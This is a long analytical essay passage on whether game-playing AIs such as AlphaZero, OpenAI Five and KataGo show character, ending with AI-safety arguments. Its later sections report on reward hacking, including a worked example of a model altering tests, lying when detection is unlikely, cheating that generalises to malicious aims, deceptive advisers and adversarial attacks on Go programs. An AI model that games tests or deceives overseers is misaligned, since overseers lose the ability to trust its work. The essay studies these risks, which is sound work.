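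Tal's account of a 1964 game against Evgeni Vasiukov bears on whether he acted for reasons. In *The Life and Games of Mikhail Tal*, he says he was considering a knight sacrifice and got lost in the variations, then began wondering how to drag a hippopotamus out of a marsh. He decided that nobody could calculate the sacrifice, and played it because it promised an interesting game. The next day he read in the newspaper that he had calculated it precisely after 40 minutes of careful thought.

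If the story is accurate, Tal treated the interest of a game as a reason to choose a move, separate from the chance of winning. As far as he could tell, the sacrifice was no better than a quiet move, so the aim of winning didn't force it. The newspaper had only the move and the time he took to go on, and it reported the wrong reason. Tal was a celebrated storyteller, so the details may be unreliable. But he could say what had mattered to him, and his friends could compare this with what he did on other occasions.

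A habit can also work against the objective without reflecting any reason the player would recognise. Christer Gerdes and Patrik Gränsmark studied 1.4 million chess games between expert players for *Strategic Behavior across Gender* (2010). Men chose more aggressive openings against women than against men, even though this reduced their chances of winning. Few of these men would have given their opponent's sex as a reason. The finding also fits situationism, since how aggressively the men played depended on whom they were playing.

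There is much less evidence about whether chess style extends to the rest of life. Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet compared children who played chess with children who didn't in *Personality Profiles of Young Chess Players* (2007). The more agreeable children were less likely to play, and the more outgoing and intellectually curious ones were more likely to. These results don't show whether bold children play boldly. Stories about famous attacking players are weak evidence because people remember the ones that fit the player's style. A better study would ask friends who know nothing about chess to rate a player's boldness, and compare their ratings with those of masters who had seen only the player's games, with the names removed.

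## Whether the style held across training runs, opponents and positions

Developers can repeat a program's training with a different random seed, the number that fixes the chance events in training, to see whether the same style develops. Nobody can raise Mikhail Tal again to see whether he would still become an attacking player. A habit that returns in every run probably comes from the game or the training method, while one that appears in only some runs belongs to a particular agent, much as a taste belongs to a particular person.

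### Four runs of AlphaZero

The four AlphaZero runs in which McGrath and colleagues studied the Berlin Defence differed only in the random seed. In the Ruy Lopez, White moves a bishop to b5, where it attacks a knight. Black can reply with the Berlin, moving the other knight to f6, or push a pawn to a6 to chase the bishop. After a million training steps, the networks gave these probabilities to Black's replies:

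| Black's reply | Run A | Run B | Run C | Run D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight to f6 (Berlin Defence) | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 7.7% |
| Pawn to a6 | 89.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 85.8% |
| Bishop to c5 | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

AlphaZero looked like a Berlin player in run B but not in run A. Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues had written in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) that AlphaZero strongly prefers the Berlin. This was true of the network they had trained, but not of AlphaZero in general.

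McGrath and colleagues see no major theoretical difference between the knight move and the pawn move, so they weren't surprised that the runs split. AlphaZero's search rule could explain the split. Suppose the two replies have the same average value, and the policy gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The search balances their bonuses by visiting them in proportion to those probabilities, so out of 800 visits, about 480 go to one reply and 320 to the other. Training then moves the policy towards the 60/40 split it already has. Nothing pulls it back to an even split, so a chance imbalance can last or grow.

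Now suppose the favoured reply is slightly worse, with an average value 0.02 lower. If the constant c in the bonus is 1, the search gives it only about 368 of the 800 visits, or 46 per cent. Training lowers its probability to match, later searches visit it even less, and it gradually disappears. The same should happen in other runs, even if chance favoured the weaker reply at first. McGrath and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits their results.

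Some things did not depend on the seed. All four networks gave the bishop move about 1 per cent. The researchers also repeated their search for human chess concepts on a second run and found that the concepts developed in much the same way. They checked only one extra run, so we don't know whether all four networks were this alike inside. The pattern makes sense, because training rewards better moves in every run, whereas a preference between two equal moves can be an accident.

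The figures describe the policy before any search, and a long search could change some of the choices. More importantly for AlphaZero's reputation, McGrath and colleagues did not count sacrifices or attacks on the king in the four runs. The advanced pawn on h6 that Sadler describes may therefore vary between runs, like the choice of the Berlin, or appear in all of them, like the knowledge that a queen is worth more than a rook. The network that learned from Stockfish's evaluations had similar habits, which makes it less likely that they were an accident of one seed. But if every run attacks, attacking does not distinguish one run from another.

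The Berlin habit doesn't look like character because it is a preference about one position and is little help in predicting what the network will do in others. A chance origin wouldn't disqualify a trait from being part of a character, since people don't choose their genes or upbringing either.

### OpenAI's second run

OpenAI also trained a second Dota 2 agent from scratch, which Berner and colleagues call Rerun. Training began in May 2019 and took two months, using the final versions of the game, the network and the training code throughout. Rerun used about a fifth of the computing that OpenAI Five had used, and it won over 98 per cent of its games against the final version of OpenAI Five.

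To compare how the two agents judged a game, the researchers fed the replay of OpenAI Five's first game against OG to successive versions of Rerun, which predicted OpenAI Five's chance of winning at each moment. As Rerun's training went on, its predictions approached those OpenAI Five had made while playing. OpenAI Five's estimate dropped about five minutes into the game, when it lost several heroes in quick succession, and rose to 95 per cent at about 18 minutes, when it killed three human heroes in a row.

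Two separate runs came to the same assessment of who was winning, at least in this game, but they might not have played it the same way. The four AlphaZero networks could all have rated the Ruy Lopez as level and still have chosen different replies.

Berner and colleagues do not describe Rerun's style or compare it with the habits they noticed in OpenAI Five, which moved its heroes between areas of the map much more often than people do and used up its items quickly. A comparison would not have isolated the effect of chance, because OpenAI stopped training Rerun once it had reached the original's level. By then, Rerun's team spirit had risen only to 0.8 instead of 1, and its horizon was six minutes instead of fourteen.

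The developers do report one difference in how the two runs learned. The Divine Rapier is a powerful item that drops when its owner dies, and either team can then pick it up. Rerun's agents got worse when they began to use it, but they kept improving when the developers repeated the experiment without letting them buy it. OpenAI Five had no such trouble, perhaps because it could buy the Rapier only after its heroes fully shared their rewards. With less sharing, an item that can change hands may make each hero's reward too erratic to predict. If so, the order in which an agent encounters parts of a game can affect what it learns, even when the final game is the same.

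### Players that differ on purpose

The AlphaZero runs differed by accident. Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, set out to make AlphaZero players differ from one another while still playing well. They trained ten players within a single network, which received the player's number as an extra input. Each player's reward was

λ × result + (1 − λ) × diversity

For player 0, λ was 1, so only the result counted. The other nine also earned a reward for putting their pieces in different places from their team-mates. This reward depended on the distance d between a player's average piece placement and that of its most similar team-mate. The researchers chose a target distance ℓ and multiplied the reward for moving apart by 1 − (d/ℓ)³. This factor is positive below the target distance, zero at the target and negative beyond it, where it draws the players back together. Without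 a limit like this, a player could become distinctive just by playing badly.

The players turned out differently. Player 2 castled early to protect its king, while player 3 castled later and sometimes on the other side of the board. Most pushed their centre pawns, but player 5 tended to develop a bishop to g2, behind a pawn on g3. In eight popular openings, the players made a variety of moves, all of which grandmasters also play.

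The varied team was stronger than ordinary AlphaZero. The two played from 74 openings, which Sadler had picked because they gave one side a large advantage and would produce fewer draws. Player 0, the strongest member of the team overall, scored 54.25 per cent, equivalent to a lead of about 30 Elo points, and most of the other players were also stronger than AlphaZero. But Player 0 wasn't the best in any single opening. When the researchers chose a player for each opening, based on the players' results in other games from it, the score rose to 57.18 per cent, a lead of about 50 points.

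Zahavy and colleagues also tested the program on five collections of puzzles that are hard for computers. On a set of 200 gathered by enthusiasts, the fully trained team solved about 9 per cent more than player 0 when it used the search results to choose among its players' answers. On the other four collections, the difference was less than 2 per cent. The team did better when a puzzle counted as solved if any player had found the answer, so different players could solve different puzzles, but the program didn't always choose the right answer.

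AlphaZero runs trained without a diversity reward showed a weaker version of the same effect. Three such runs with different seeds together solved more puzzles than a single run. The accidental differences between runs therefore go beyond a few opening moves.

This is good evidence that players can pursue winning in many styles. It doesn't show how much styles would vary if players were rewarded only for winning, because nine of the ten were also rewarded for being different. It also doesn't show that some were bold and others cautious, because the researchers measured where the pieces stood, and a player can castle late for aggressive or defensive reasons.

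Longer searches also seem to narrow the differences between the players. In 3,233 opening positions, the ten players chose an average of 2.45 different moves between them when each search ran 400 simulations, and 1.65 when it ran 100,000. This fits Kasparov's idea that strong players converge on the truth about chess, and Zahavy and colleagues mention a similar theory, in which variety is greatest at middling levels of skill. But the players had also trained with 400 simulations, so their variety may have been tuned to that amount of search. Weaker play wasn't always more varied, since the players averaged only 1.26 different moves with one simulation.

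### OpenAI Five against the public

In April 2019 the public could play against OpenAI Five in games that OpenAI called the Arena. The developers knew that clever strategies could beat their earlier one-against-one program, and they wanted to find out whether the same was true of OpenAI Five. Of the 3,193 teams that played it, 29 beat it, some more than once, for a total of 42 wins. Excluding the games that the human side abandoned lowers OpenAI Five's win rate only from 99.4 to 99.0 per cent.

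Berner and colleagues do not say how the winning teams played. If most of them avoided early fights and waited, as human teams did successfully in 2018, this would suggest that OpenAI Five still had some of its old weakness and perhaps its old style. If they won in many unrelated ways, this would suggest that OpenAI Five lost because of occasional mistakes.

The Arena is excellent evidence that OpenAI Five stayed strong against a great variety of opponents. It is much weaker evidence about whether the program stayed aggressive, because a team can win 99 per cent of its games by attacking early or by waiting for errors. No one has published a count of how soon OpenAI Five attacked in these games, or of whether it attacked weak teams sooner than strong ones. Each team also played only a few games, just over two on average, whereas N0tail had thought OG would need 50 to learn to beat the program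 reliably.

### Go programs in unusual positions

Go programs trained in the same way as AlphaZero have lost to opponents trained to exploit their weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to attack a fixed version of KataGo. The attacker won more than 97 per cent of its games, even when KataGo searched deeply enough to be far stronger than any person.

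Human amateurs could beat the attacker at Go. It beat KataGo by steering the game towards unusual positions in which KataGo failed to detect that a large ring of its own stones was in danger. The same approach worked against other strong Go programs, and human experts could learn to use it. Wang and colleagues also cite a separate attack that won 65 per cent of its games against a copy of AlphaZero searching 800 positions per move.

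Two years later, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined three ways to remove the weakness:

- KataGo's developer had added positions of the dangerous kind to its self-play training. The new version never lost to the original attacker, but after some further training the attacker won 92 per cent of its games.
- The researchers alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The final version of KataGo beat all the earlier attackers. A newly trained one still won 81 per cent of its games against it at a moderate depth of search, after less than 5 per cent as much training.
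- They replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a different one and trained it to professional level. The same kind of attack beat it too.

The weakness persisted when the network changed, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes it. An agent that always faces an opponent that shares its strengths and blind spots may never reach the positions that would expose those blind spots. AlphaStar's league included exploiters to prevent this, and their role was much the same as that of the attackers in the nine rounds.

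These results show that patterns seen in ordinary games can be very poor predictors of play in strange ones. Someone who had watched KataGo defend its stones against professionals would have expected it to defend the ring as well. The results don't bear directly on aggression, because the attackers exploited KataGo's mistaken judgement about safety rather than a willingness to take risks.

AlphaZero also struggled with unfamiliar chess positions. Zahavy and colleagues gave a quickly trained version 53 positions built to confuse computers, many of them blocked positions where extra pieces don't help, and it solved under 4 per cent. After it trained on self-play games that began from those positions, without being shown the answers, it solved 96 per cent. AlphaZero's bold-looking sacrifices depend on its estimates of a position's value, and those estimates may be badly wrong in unfamiliar positions.

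The blind spot in Go is also more stable than AlphaZero's choice of opening. It appears in separately trained programs, and several attempts to remove it have failed. Winning plainly doesn't require it. But persistence alone doesn't make a trait part of a program's character. Nobody would call the blind spot part of KataGo's character, because losing the stones gives the program nothing it could be said to want.

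### AlphaZero under altered rules

Tomašev and colleagues changed the positions AlphaZero met by changing the rules of chess. They tried nine alterations and trained a new network from random parameters for each. All had the same settings and the same kind of reward. Kramnik, a co-author of the paper, then studied games that each network had played against itself and described the kind of chess that resulted. The team also estimated the value of each piece from the results of 10,000 games. Six of the ten rule sets show the range:

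| Rules | Play, as Kramnik describes it | Knight, in pawns | Rook, in pawns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | – | 3.05 | 5.63 |
| No castling | Exposed kings, attack and counter-attack | 2.97 | 5.02 |
| No castling for the first ten moves | Slower and more closed | 3.14 | 5.37 |
| Pawns never move two squares | Slow and strategic | 2.95 | 5.36 |
| Pawns can always move two squares | Dynamic, with many attacking chances | 2.25 | 3.58 |
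| Pawns can also move sideways | Very complex, often tactical | 1.80 | 2.99 |

"Aggressive" fits some of these networks and not others. When castling was illegal for the first ten moves, AlphaZero generally chose closed positions and waited until it could castle. The reward and the way the network learned hadn't changed, but attacking had become less attractive, so the networks did less of it. In all ten rule sets, AlphaZero also drew a larger share of its games when it had a minute per move instead of a second, so some of the excitement depended on mistakes.

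What counted as a sacrifice also depended on the rules. Giving up a knight for two pawns is normally a concession in chess, but it is a slight gain if pawns can move sideways, and the networks often made such exchanges in that variant. A spectator who still valued a knight at three pawns would have thought them reckless. Kramnik found some of the variant's patterns "alien" to someone used to ordinary chess, which supports the view that the word reflects how unfamiliar the play is to the spectator.

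The experiment compares ten agents that each learned one set of rules, so it tests the training method. It doesn't show how the AlphaZero that Kasparov admired would have played if castling had become illegal after it was trained. A bold person who takes up a slower game may keep looking for attacks where they don't work, and nobody checked whether AlphaZero would. Kramnik's descriptions are also broad summaries, and he had publicly promoted chess without castling before the paper appeared.

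Two of the variants are relevant to whether AlphaZero's style was "uncompromising". In one, players could capture their own pieces, and AlphaZero occasionally took its own queen when it was already winning. In another, leaving the opponent without a legal move counted as a win instead of a draw. AlphaZero won 37 per cent of its decisive games this way, often when it could have given checkmate. Tomašev and colleagues point out that it was not rewarded for winning quickly. For the same reason, Leela was slow to finish endgames it was already winning.

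### Whether the agents acted for reasons

AlphaZero acts on reasons in a weak sense. Its value estimate responds to the safety of the two kings, so if we moved a defender away from the enemy king, it might well attack where it had previously held back. But king safety affects its choices only as a predictor of who will win. Nobody has reported a test of whether AlphaZero valued attacking in itself. To show that it did, a test would have to find cases where it attacked even though this lowered its expected result, and kept doing so until the reduction became too large.

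Zahavy and colleagues' players come closer, because nine of them had an aim besides winning. When the researchers removed the diversity reward and its value estimate from the trained players' choice of moves, combining the players' answers to puzzles brought a smaller gain. So the extra aim was influencing their choices, with λ setting its weight relative to winning. This is the kind of evidence the fourth test requires, though it concerns a preference for unusual piece placement that the researchers had written into the reward. Aristotle's question also remains open, since weighing two numbers may not amount to choosing something for its own sake.

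AlphaZero could not ruthlessly disregard harm to its opponent, because it had no information about such harm. Its input was the board position and the game's recent history, with nothing about the person or program it was playing.

### Beyond the game

The last test is whether a bold player is also bold outside the game, and we can't run it on these systems. AlphaZero's chess network takes only chess positions as input, and each of its 4,672 outputs stands for a way of moving a piece from some square. If we described a risky investment to it in numbers, the network would treat the numbers as pieces on squares and return probabilities for chess moves. OpenAI Five takes in about 16,000 values, such as the health of its heroes and the time until nightfall in the game, and can only respond with commands to a hero.

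Someone who plays chess boldly and drives timidly fails the test, because they have shown that their boldness is narrow. AlphaZero's chess network hasn't failed it, because it can only play chess. The versions that played shogi and Go don't help, because they were separate networks. If all three attacked, we would learn something about the training method they shared.

Dota 2 allows a narrower version of the test because it combines several activities. OpenAI Five was quick to fight, use up items and buy back dead heroes. This readiness to use its resources appeared in more than one part of its play, which makes it broader than a habit of pushing one pawn. However, the same reward and horizon applied to all these decisions and could have produced the whole pattern, and the pattern was only seen within one game.

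The table sets the three descriptions against the five tests, with evidence from the whole record:

| Test | "Aggressive" | "Alien" | "Uncompromising" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pattern recurs | Yes for AlphaZero, according to people who studied many games, but untested on a random sample. Yes for OpenAI Five in 2018 | In some moves, though much of the play resembles people's | Yes, in the sense that only the result counted for AlphaZero |
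| It holds under changed conditions | AlphaZero kept it in openings it had not chosen. Untested across its training runs. OpenAI Five became more patient; untested in Rerun and the Arena | No, it fades as people get used to the moves. Untested across separate AlphaStar leagues | Partly. AlphaZero could look relentless in a close game and careless in a won one |
| The objective doesn't force it | Partly. Equally strong players can differ in style, but their appetite for risk is untested | Partly. Some strange moves are better, and others are one choice among equals | No, it follows from AlphaZero's reward |
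| It reflects something the agent weighs as a reason | Untested for attack as an end in itself | Doesn't apply, since the word compares the play with people's | No evidence. The agent had no competing consideration to set aside |
| It extends beyond one activity | Impossible to test outside the game | Impossible to test outside the game | Impossible to test outside the game |

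## What the record suggests about systems trained on reward instead of human text

Some people treat game-playing programs as a preview of more advanced AI. Language models learn from human writing and may pick up some human decency from it. AlphaZero learned only from results, so its play might hint at what other systems trained that way would be like. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. AlphaZero, OpenAI Five and AlphaStar had no human character to copy.
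2. They pursued whatever their training scored and ignored everything else.
3. Stronger systems trained on reward and their own experience will resemble them in both respects.
4. Such systems will therefore be ruthless, alien or both.

### Nobody to copy

The testimony doesn't support the idea that a lack of human examples makes a program's play look alien. AlphaZero had no human play to copy, OpenAI Five had almost none, and AlphaStar had some. If the idea were right, AlphaStar should have seemed the most human of the three and AlphaZero one of the strangest. But Kelazhur found AlphaStar's play extremely unusual, while Sadler and Regan found much of AlphaZero's chess intuitive, and Mok thought AlphaGo Zero more human than the versions trained on human games. The comparison is loose because the games and judges differ.

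An agent can also copy someone's moves without copying their character. A recording of a StarCraft II game shows what a player built and where the army went, but not how the player treats a friend in trouble. AlphaStar therefore had human habits to copy, but almost none of the behaviour we use to judge whether a person is kind or ruthless. In that sense, none of the three agents had a human character to copy.

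### Whether the agents wanted to win

AlphaZero didn't favor larger margins of victory, which fits the claim that the agents learned only what training scored. OpenAI Five is a better test, because it could earn more points without becoming more likely to win, and the reverse. Training failed to find at least one change that would have made OpenAI Five win more often, probably because the change earned no extra points.

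Pursuing a score in this sense doesn't mean wanting it. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) that reward shapes an agent's policy without necessarily becoming its goal. In the simplest methods, after the agent takes action a in situation s, training changes the network's parameters θ by

Δθ = η × A × ∇ log π(a | s)

The last term is the direction of change that makes the action more probable. A measures how much better the action turned out than expected, and η sets the size of the step. Reward enters only through A, which determines how strongly training reinforces the action. The formula does not give the agent a desire for reward. If a program earns points for reaching a coin that is always at the right-hand end of the course, it might learn to look for coins or just to run to the right.

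OpenAI Five fits Turner's account well. It was trained with a method of this kind, and it received no reward during its match against OG. Its early buybacks could have been a habit that had earned reward in training, without the program seeking reward during the match.

The account fits AlphaZero less well. AlphaZero's search scores continuations by their actual or predicted results, so the program uses a measure of winning during play as well as training. If we reversed the sign of every score in the search, the program would start choosing moves that lead to its own defeat, even though the network was unchanged and its policy still gave good moves a high probability. It therefore seems fair to call winning AlphaZero's goal.

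Part of Turner's distinction still applies to AlphaZero. Its search aims at checkmate, not at a higher number in DeepMind's training records. The two always go together in chess, so no game could reveal a difference. But a system acting in the world might be able to earn a high score either by doing its job or by tampering with the measurement, and it would then matter which it had learned to pursue.

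Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think that a chess engine already wants to win in the sense that matters. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they point to its persistence in protecting its pieces and finding a new plan when the opponent blocks one. In their view, whether the engine feels anything makes no difference to someone trying to beat it.

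The games largely support this description. KataGo was persistent too, but amateurs could use tricks to beat it in positions it misjudged. Leela was slow to finish won endgames, which suggests that it protected the win but had no preference for finishing sooner.

AlphaZero isn't ruthless in Aristotle's sense, because it had no information about harm to anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares's warning could still be right, even if none of these programs has a character. A system that can find its way around obstacles and has no reason to spare what is in its way can do great harm without any motive we would call ruthless.

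### Ruthless by default

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of AI systems that would learn as brains do, makes the most direct case for expecting artificial superintelligence (ASI) to be ruthless. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (Byrnes, 2026), he starts from the fact that random actions almost never build a successful company or produce a new science. If an AI system does such things, something must explain how it finds the right actions.

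Byrnes thinks only two explanations work in practice. The system may imitate people by doing what it predicts a skilled person would do. Or it may have preferences about how the future turns out and search for actions that satisfy them, which he calls consequentialism. Reinforcement learning and planning algorithms produce consequentialism, and Byrnes expects them to produce ruthlessness too unless developers find a way to prevent it. In his view, people also learn through something like reinforcement learning, but evolution gave them social instincts that restrain them.

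He worries that strong optimisation can turn harmless aims into dangerous ones. For example, a reward for making the user happy could lead an agent to drug the user, and a penalty for lying could teach an agent to avoid getting caught.

Some simple arithmetic shows how the penalty for lying could fail. Suppose a lie gains the agent g points, the penalty is F points and the chance of discovery is p. Lying then changes the expected score by

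g − pF

If g is 1 and F is 10, lying increases expected reward whenever p, the chance of discovery, is below 10 per cent. The collision penalties for Gran Turismo Sophy did not have this weakness, because the game recorded every contact between cars, so p was 1. AlphaZero could not cheat, because its search considered only legal moves.

Turner's argument gives some reason for hope. An agent whose lies were nearly always caught in training might become honest, and stay honest when nobody could check. This is more plausible for an agent that acts from trained habits than for one that searches for the highest-scoring action each time, because a thorough search would tend to find the cases in which lying scores higher. A large part of the disagreement is therefore about how much future systems will search and what score they will use.

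Playing style matters very little to Byrnes's argument. A patient player can search for a win as single-mindedly as an aggressive one. AlphaZero's reward did not change when it played slowly under the rule that delayed castling. OpenAI Five was pursuing points both when it chased heroes under their towers in 2018 and when it retreated in 2019. Byrnes says he is happy to have ruthless programs play chess or design computer chips. If he is right, AlphaZero's playing style, whether aggressive or cautious, is not evidence of how dangerous it is.

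### Rewards that people can change

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, are much more hopeful. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that agents should learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions, because copying people limits them to what people already know. They want rewards to be "grounded", meaning based on what happens in the world. For example, an expert might judge a cake recipe by reading it, but a grounded reward would come from someone who had eaten the cake.

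Silver and Sutton accept that pursuing one fixed signal would not produce an assistant that people could direct. They propose a second neural network that chooses and combines signals to suit the user's goal. For someone who wants to get fitter, the reward might be

r = w₁ × sleep + w₂ × steps − w₃ × resting heart rate

The user's feedback would change the weights. If the agent pushed the user to walk to exhaustion, the user could say so, and the system would lower w₂. The agent pursues the grounded signals, while a slower process adjusts the reward to improve the user's satisfaction.

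Silver and Sutton apply this idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a system that is told to make paperclips and uses up everything on Earth to make them. They suggest that signs of human concern could change the reward long before that happened. They compare this to the way people revise the goals they set one another, and admit that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

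The record gives this proposal some support. OpenAI's developers changed how far ahead the agent looked and how much reward its heroes shared, and its play changed during the same period. Sony's developers adjusted the racing program's penalties until stewards accepted its driving. In both cases, people noticed unwanted behaviour and changed the training.

But those agents could influence their developers' judgement only by playing. An assistant that talks to its user every day has other ways to raise the user's reported satisfaction, such as flattery or discouraging complaints. Byrnes's example of the drugged user therefore applies to this proposal. If the slower process rewards satisfaction, it may also reward whatever makes the user say they are satisfied.

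Byrnes set out his objections to the plan in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He does not think existing systems prove his case. In the discussion of that essay, he said he expected developers to keep fixing faults by observing them and retraining, and he attributed the dishonesty of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, to a minor problem with its training. Like Silver and Sutton, he is thinking about future systems in which reinforcement learning has a much larger role.

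Silver and Sutton also acknowledge that agents acting on their own for months give people fewer chances to step in, and that agents that move away from human ways of thinking may be harder to understand. They expect the slowness of the physical world to offer some protection, since even an AI-designed drug would need time for trials. Chess imposed no such delay on AlphaZero, which finished its training within hours.

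### Whether strangeness helps

Miller and colleagues tentatively suggest that AlphaZero's alien style makes it a better model for artificial general intelligence, a system with abilities as broad as a person's. Their reason is that strange play makes us less inclined to think of the program as a person.

The strangeness had little of that effect on the experts. Kasparov saw a style like his own in AlphaZero's play, and Sadler saw purpose in it. Any such benefit would also shrink as people got used to the play.

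Their proposed experiment is more useful for understanding deception. It would train some chess advisers to help the player win and others to secretly make the player lose, without telling the player which kind is giving the advice. A deceptive adviser can't just recommend terrible moves, because the player would stop listening. It has to find moves that look good to a person but turn out badly later, which depends on how people see chess as well as on the rules. Self-play would not teach it how people see chess, so it would also need to play people or study their games.

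Deceiving people requires some knowledge of how they think, so a system that had never encountered people would be a poor liar at first, even if it didn't care about honesty. Language models learn how people think from the same text that may give them decent habits. An agent trained by reward among people could learn from experience how to deceive them without also learning their reasons for being honest.

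### What the games leave out

Unlike the wider world, chess, Dota 2 and StarCraft II have fixed rules, clear winners and nobody outside the game who could get hurt. Not all of these differences weaken the argument.

The strongest reason not to infer ruthlessness from these games is that they are zero-sum. Beating the opponent is the whole task, and even a kind grandmaster tries to do it. How hard an agent tries to win therefore shows very little about how it would behave when both sides could gain. OpenAI Five's heroes learned to die for one another once they shared rewards with their teammates, but they didn't share rewards with their opponents. Sharing a reward doesn't guarantee good cooperation either. In the kitchen game Overcooked, agents trained through self-play got in the way of the people they played with.

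Chess has no bystanders, so nobody could observe whether AlphaZero would harm or spare one. This lack of evidence gives us no reason to think that a similar agent would spare them. Any restraint would have to come from the agent's reward, its training data or some other part of its design.

Closed rules also limit the evidence, because they prevent the behaviour that worries Byrnes. A program that can only make legal moves can't bribe the arbiter, so its clean record isn't reassuring. Silver and Sutton concede that earlier reward-trained agents never moved from closed simulations to open-ended problems. Even within StarCraft II, the version of AlphaStar trained without human data was weaker than the easiest built-in bot. These limits cast doubt on whether stronger systems of this kind will arrive soon, or at all, but they give no reason to expect such systems to be gentle.

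Exact scoring made the games safer than most real tasks. Developers want a chess program to win, and a few lines of code can check whether it has. *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI*, a set of questions and answers on the Alignment Forum, points out that developers generally write rewards in code rather than ordinary language. Code that recognises consideration for others is much harder to write. When a score only approximates what people want, pursuing it single-mindedly can do harm that it couldn't do in chess, so the difference between games and real tasks strengthens the worry.

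The games therefore support a narrower claim than the argument makes, which is that agents do not reliably develop a concern for something that neither their reward nor their data gives them reason to consider. The racing program, for example, drove too aggressively when its developers relaxed the penalties for contact. This suggests that developers can't leave other people's interests out of the reward and expect the agent to respect them anyway. It doesn't show that an agent trained by reward must be ruthless, since developers can include those interests in the reward.

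### Language models are closer to AlphaStar

The persona selection model (2026) is an account by Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, of how a language model can get something like a character from people. On this account, a model first learns to predict enormous amounts of human text, which requires it to imitate many kinds of people and fictional characters. Further training then selects and refines one of these, the helpful assistant that users talk to.

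The account also explains why a small change in training can have wide effects. Anthropic discusses experiments in which training a model to cheat at programming tasks made it express malicious aims in unrelated conversations. In human writing, someone who cheats is often dishonest in other ways, so learning to cheat may change the model's character more broadly. Training AlphaZero to sacrifice more pieces wouldn't affect its honesty, because it had never learned about people who are bold or honest. Researchers can therefore test whether a language model's traits extend beyond one activity, which they couldn't do with AlphaZero.

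Byrnes partly agrees. In *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he writes that people have a built-in drive to win others' approval, and that language models show some of the resulting behaviour because they imitate people. Optimists find this hopeful, while pessimists reply that the behaviour is fake or fragile and will break down as models become more powerful.

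Most current language models don't learn from human text alone. Developers first train them to imitate it and then use reinforcement learning, with rewards for things like correct answers and working code. AlphaStar went through the same two stages. It also paid a penalty for departing from human play, and developers often add a similar penalty when they train language models. A common version aims for the highest value of

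average reward − β × D(π, π₀)

Here π is the current policy and π₀ is the policy the model had before reinforcement learning. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, and β sets the strength of the penalty. When the model has a single choice to make, the best policy gives each action a the probability

π(a) ∝ π₀(a) × e^(r(a)/β)

where r(a) is the action's reward. Suppose a model has to fix a faulty program. It can repair the fault or alter the test that detects it. The original model alters the test 1 per cent of the time, and a badly designed reward gives this one point more than an honest repair. The result depends heavily on β:

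| β | Chance of altering the test after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 0.2 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% |

The model behaves almost as it did before if the penalty is strong, but nearly always cheats if it is weak, even though it began with the same habits in both cases. How human the final system will be therefore depends on what the reward favours and how strongly training optimises for it, as well as on whether the system started from human data.

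AlphaStar's play shows this too, since it seemed so unusual to Kelazhur even though the program first learned from human games. Silver and Sutton cite AlphaProof as a similar example. This DeepMind program, which reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024, started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated a hundred million more through reinforcement learning. They say it proves theorems quite differently from human mathematicians.

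AlphaStar and language models both learn by copying humans, but AlphaStar copied a narrow skill, whereas language models copy text in which people explain their values, apologise and argue about what is right. If human data can pass on anything like a character, a language model's training data contains far more that could do so. This is a reason not to treat AlphaZero, which learned without human games, as a guide to language models, and to be careful even with AlphaStar.

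Byrnes thinks language models still get nearly all their abilities from imitation. A 2026 interview with him about how he expects advanced AI to arrive says reward training adds a "thin layer" of consequentialism. The interviewer had asked to speak to him after being surprised that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had become so capable while staying friendly and open to correction. Claude's behaviour counts against the idea that any amount of reward training makes a system ruthless. It is weaker evidence against Byrnes's view, because he expects the danger to come when systems get most of their abilities from reward training.

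To explain why he expects that to happen, Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, to see whether they could build up new sciences as humanity did. He argues that they would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep, and that only testing the ideas by their consequences would work for so long. Over the centuries, what the models had learned from people would matter less.

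A reader replied beneath Byrnes's essay that people in the box would also judge ideas by their consequences, but would keep their social instincts. If a model had copied those instincts well enough, perhaps it could keep them too. Byrnes doubts that today's models can imitate how a person learns and changes over time, as opposed to what the person is like at a given moment. Neither the games nor current language models settle this. AlphaStar's penalty preserved the human influence, but only for 44 days and in one game.

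### Training without human data in 2026

Silver left DeepMind and is now trying to build a much more general system without human examples. His London company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation, according to Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders,' hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*. Three of the six people who joined in September had worked on AlphaStar. The British government also invested through its fund Sovereign AI (2026).

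The plan goes further than AlphaStar's training did. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, Huang and Lin describe a system that will learn everything from basic movement to scientific discovery through its own experience. They summarise the method as "No pre-training. No imitation." Silver gave his reason in a Heidelberg talk reported by Physics World, saying that supplying a system with human knowledge doesn't answer the deepest question in AI, which is how a system can learn to solve problems for itself.

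Sutton has also started a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that Sutton wanted to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* introduces their aim as agents that keep learning from their own experience "rather than from us". The two argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent must keep updating what it has learned. If they are right, people couldn't check such an agent's habits once and assume they would last.

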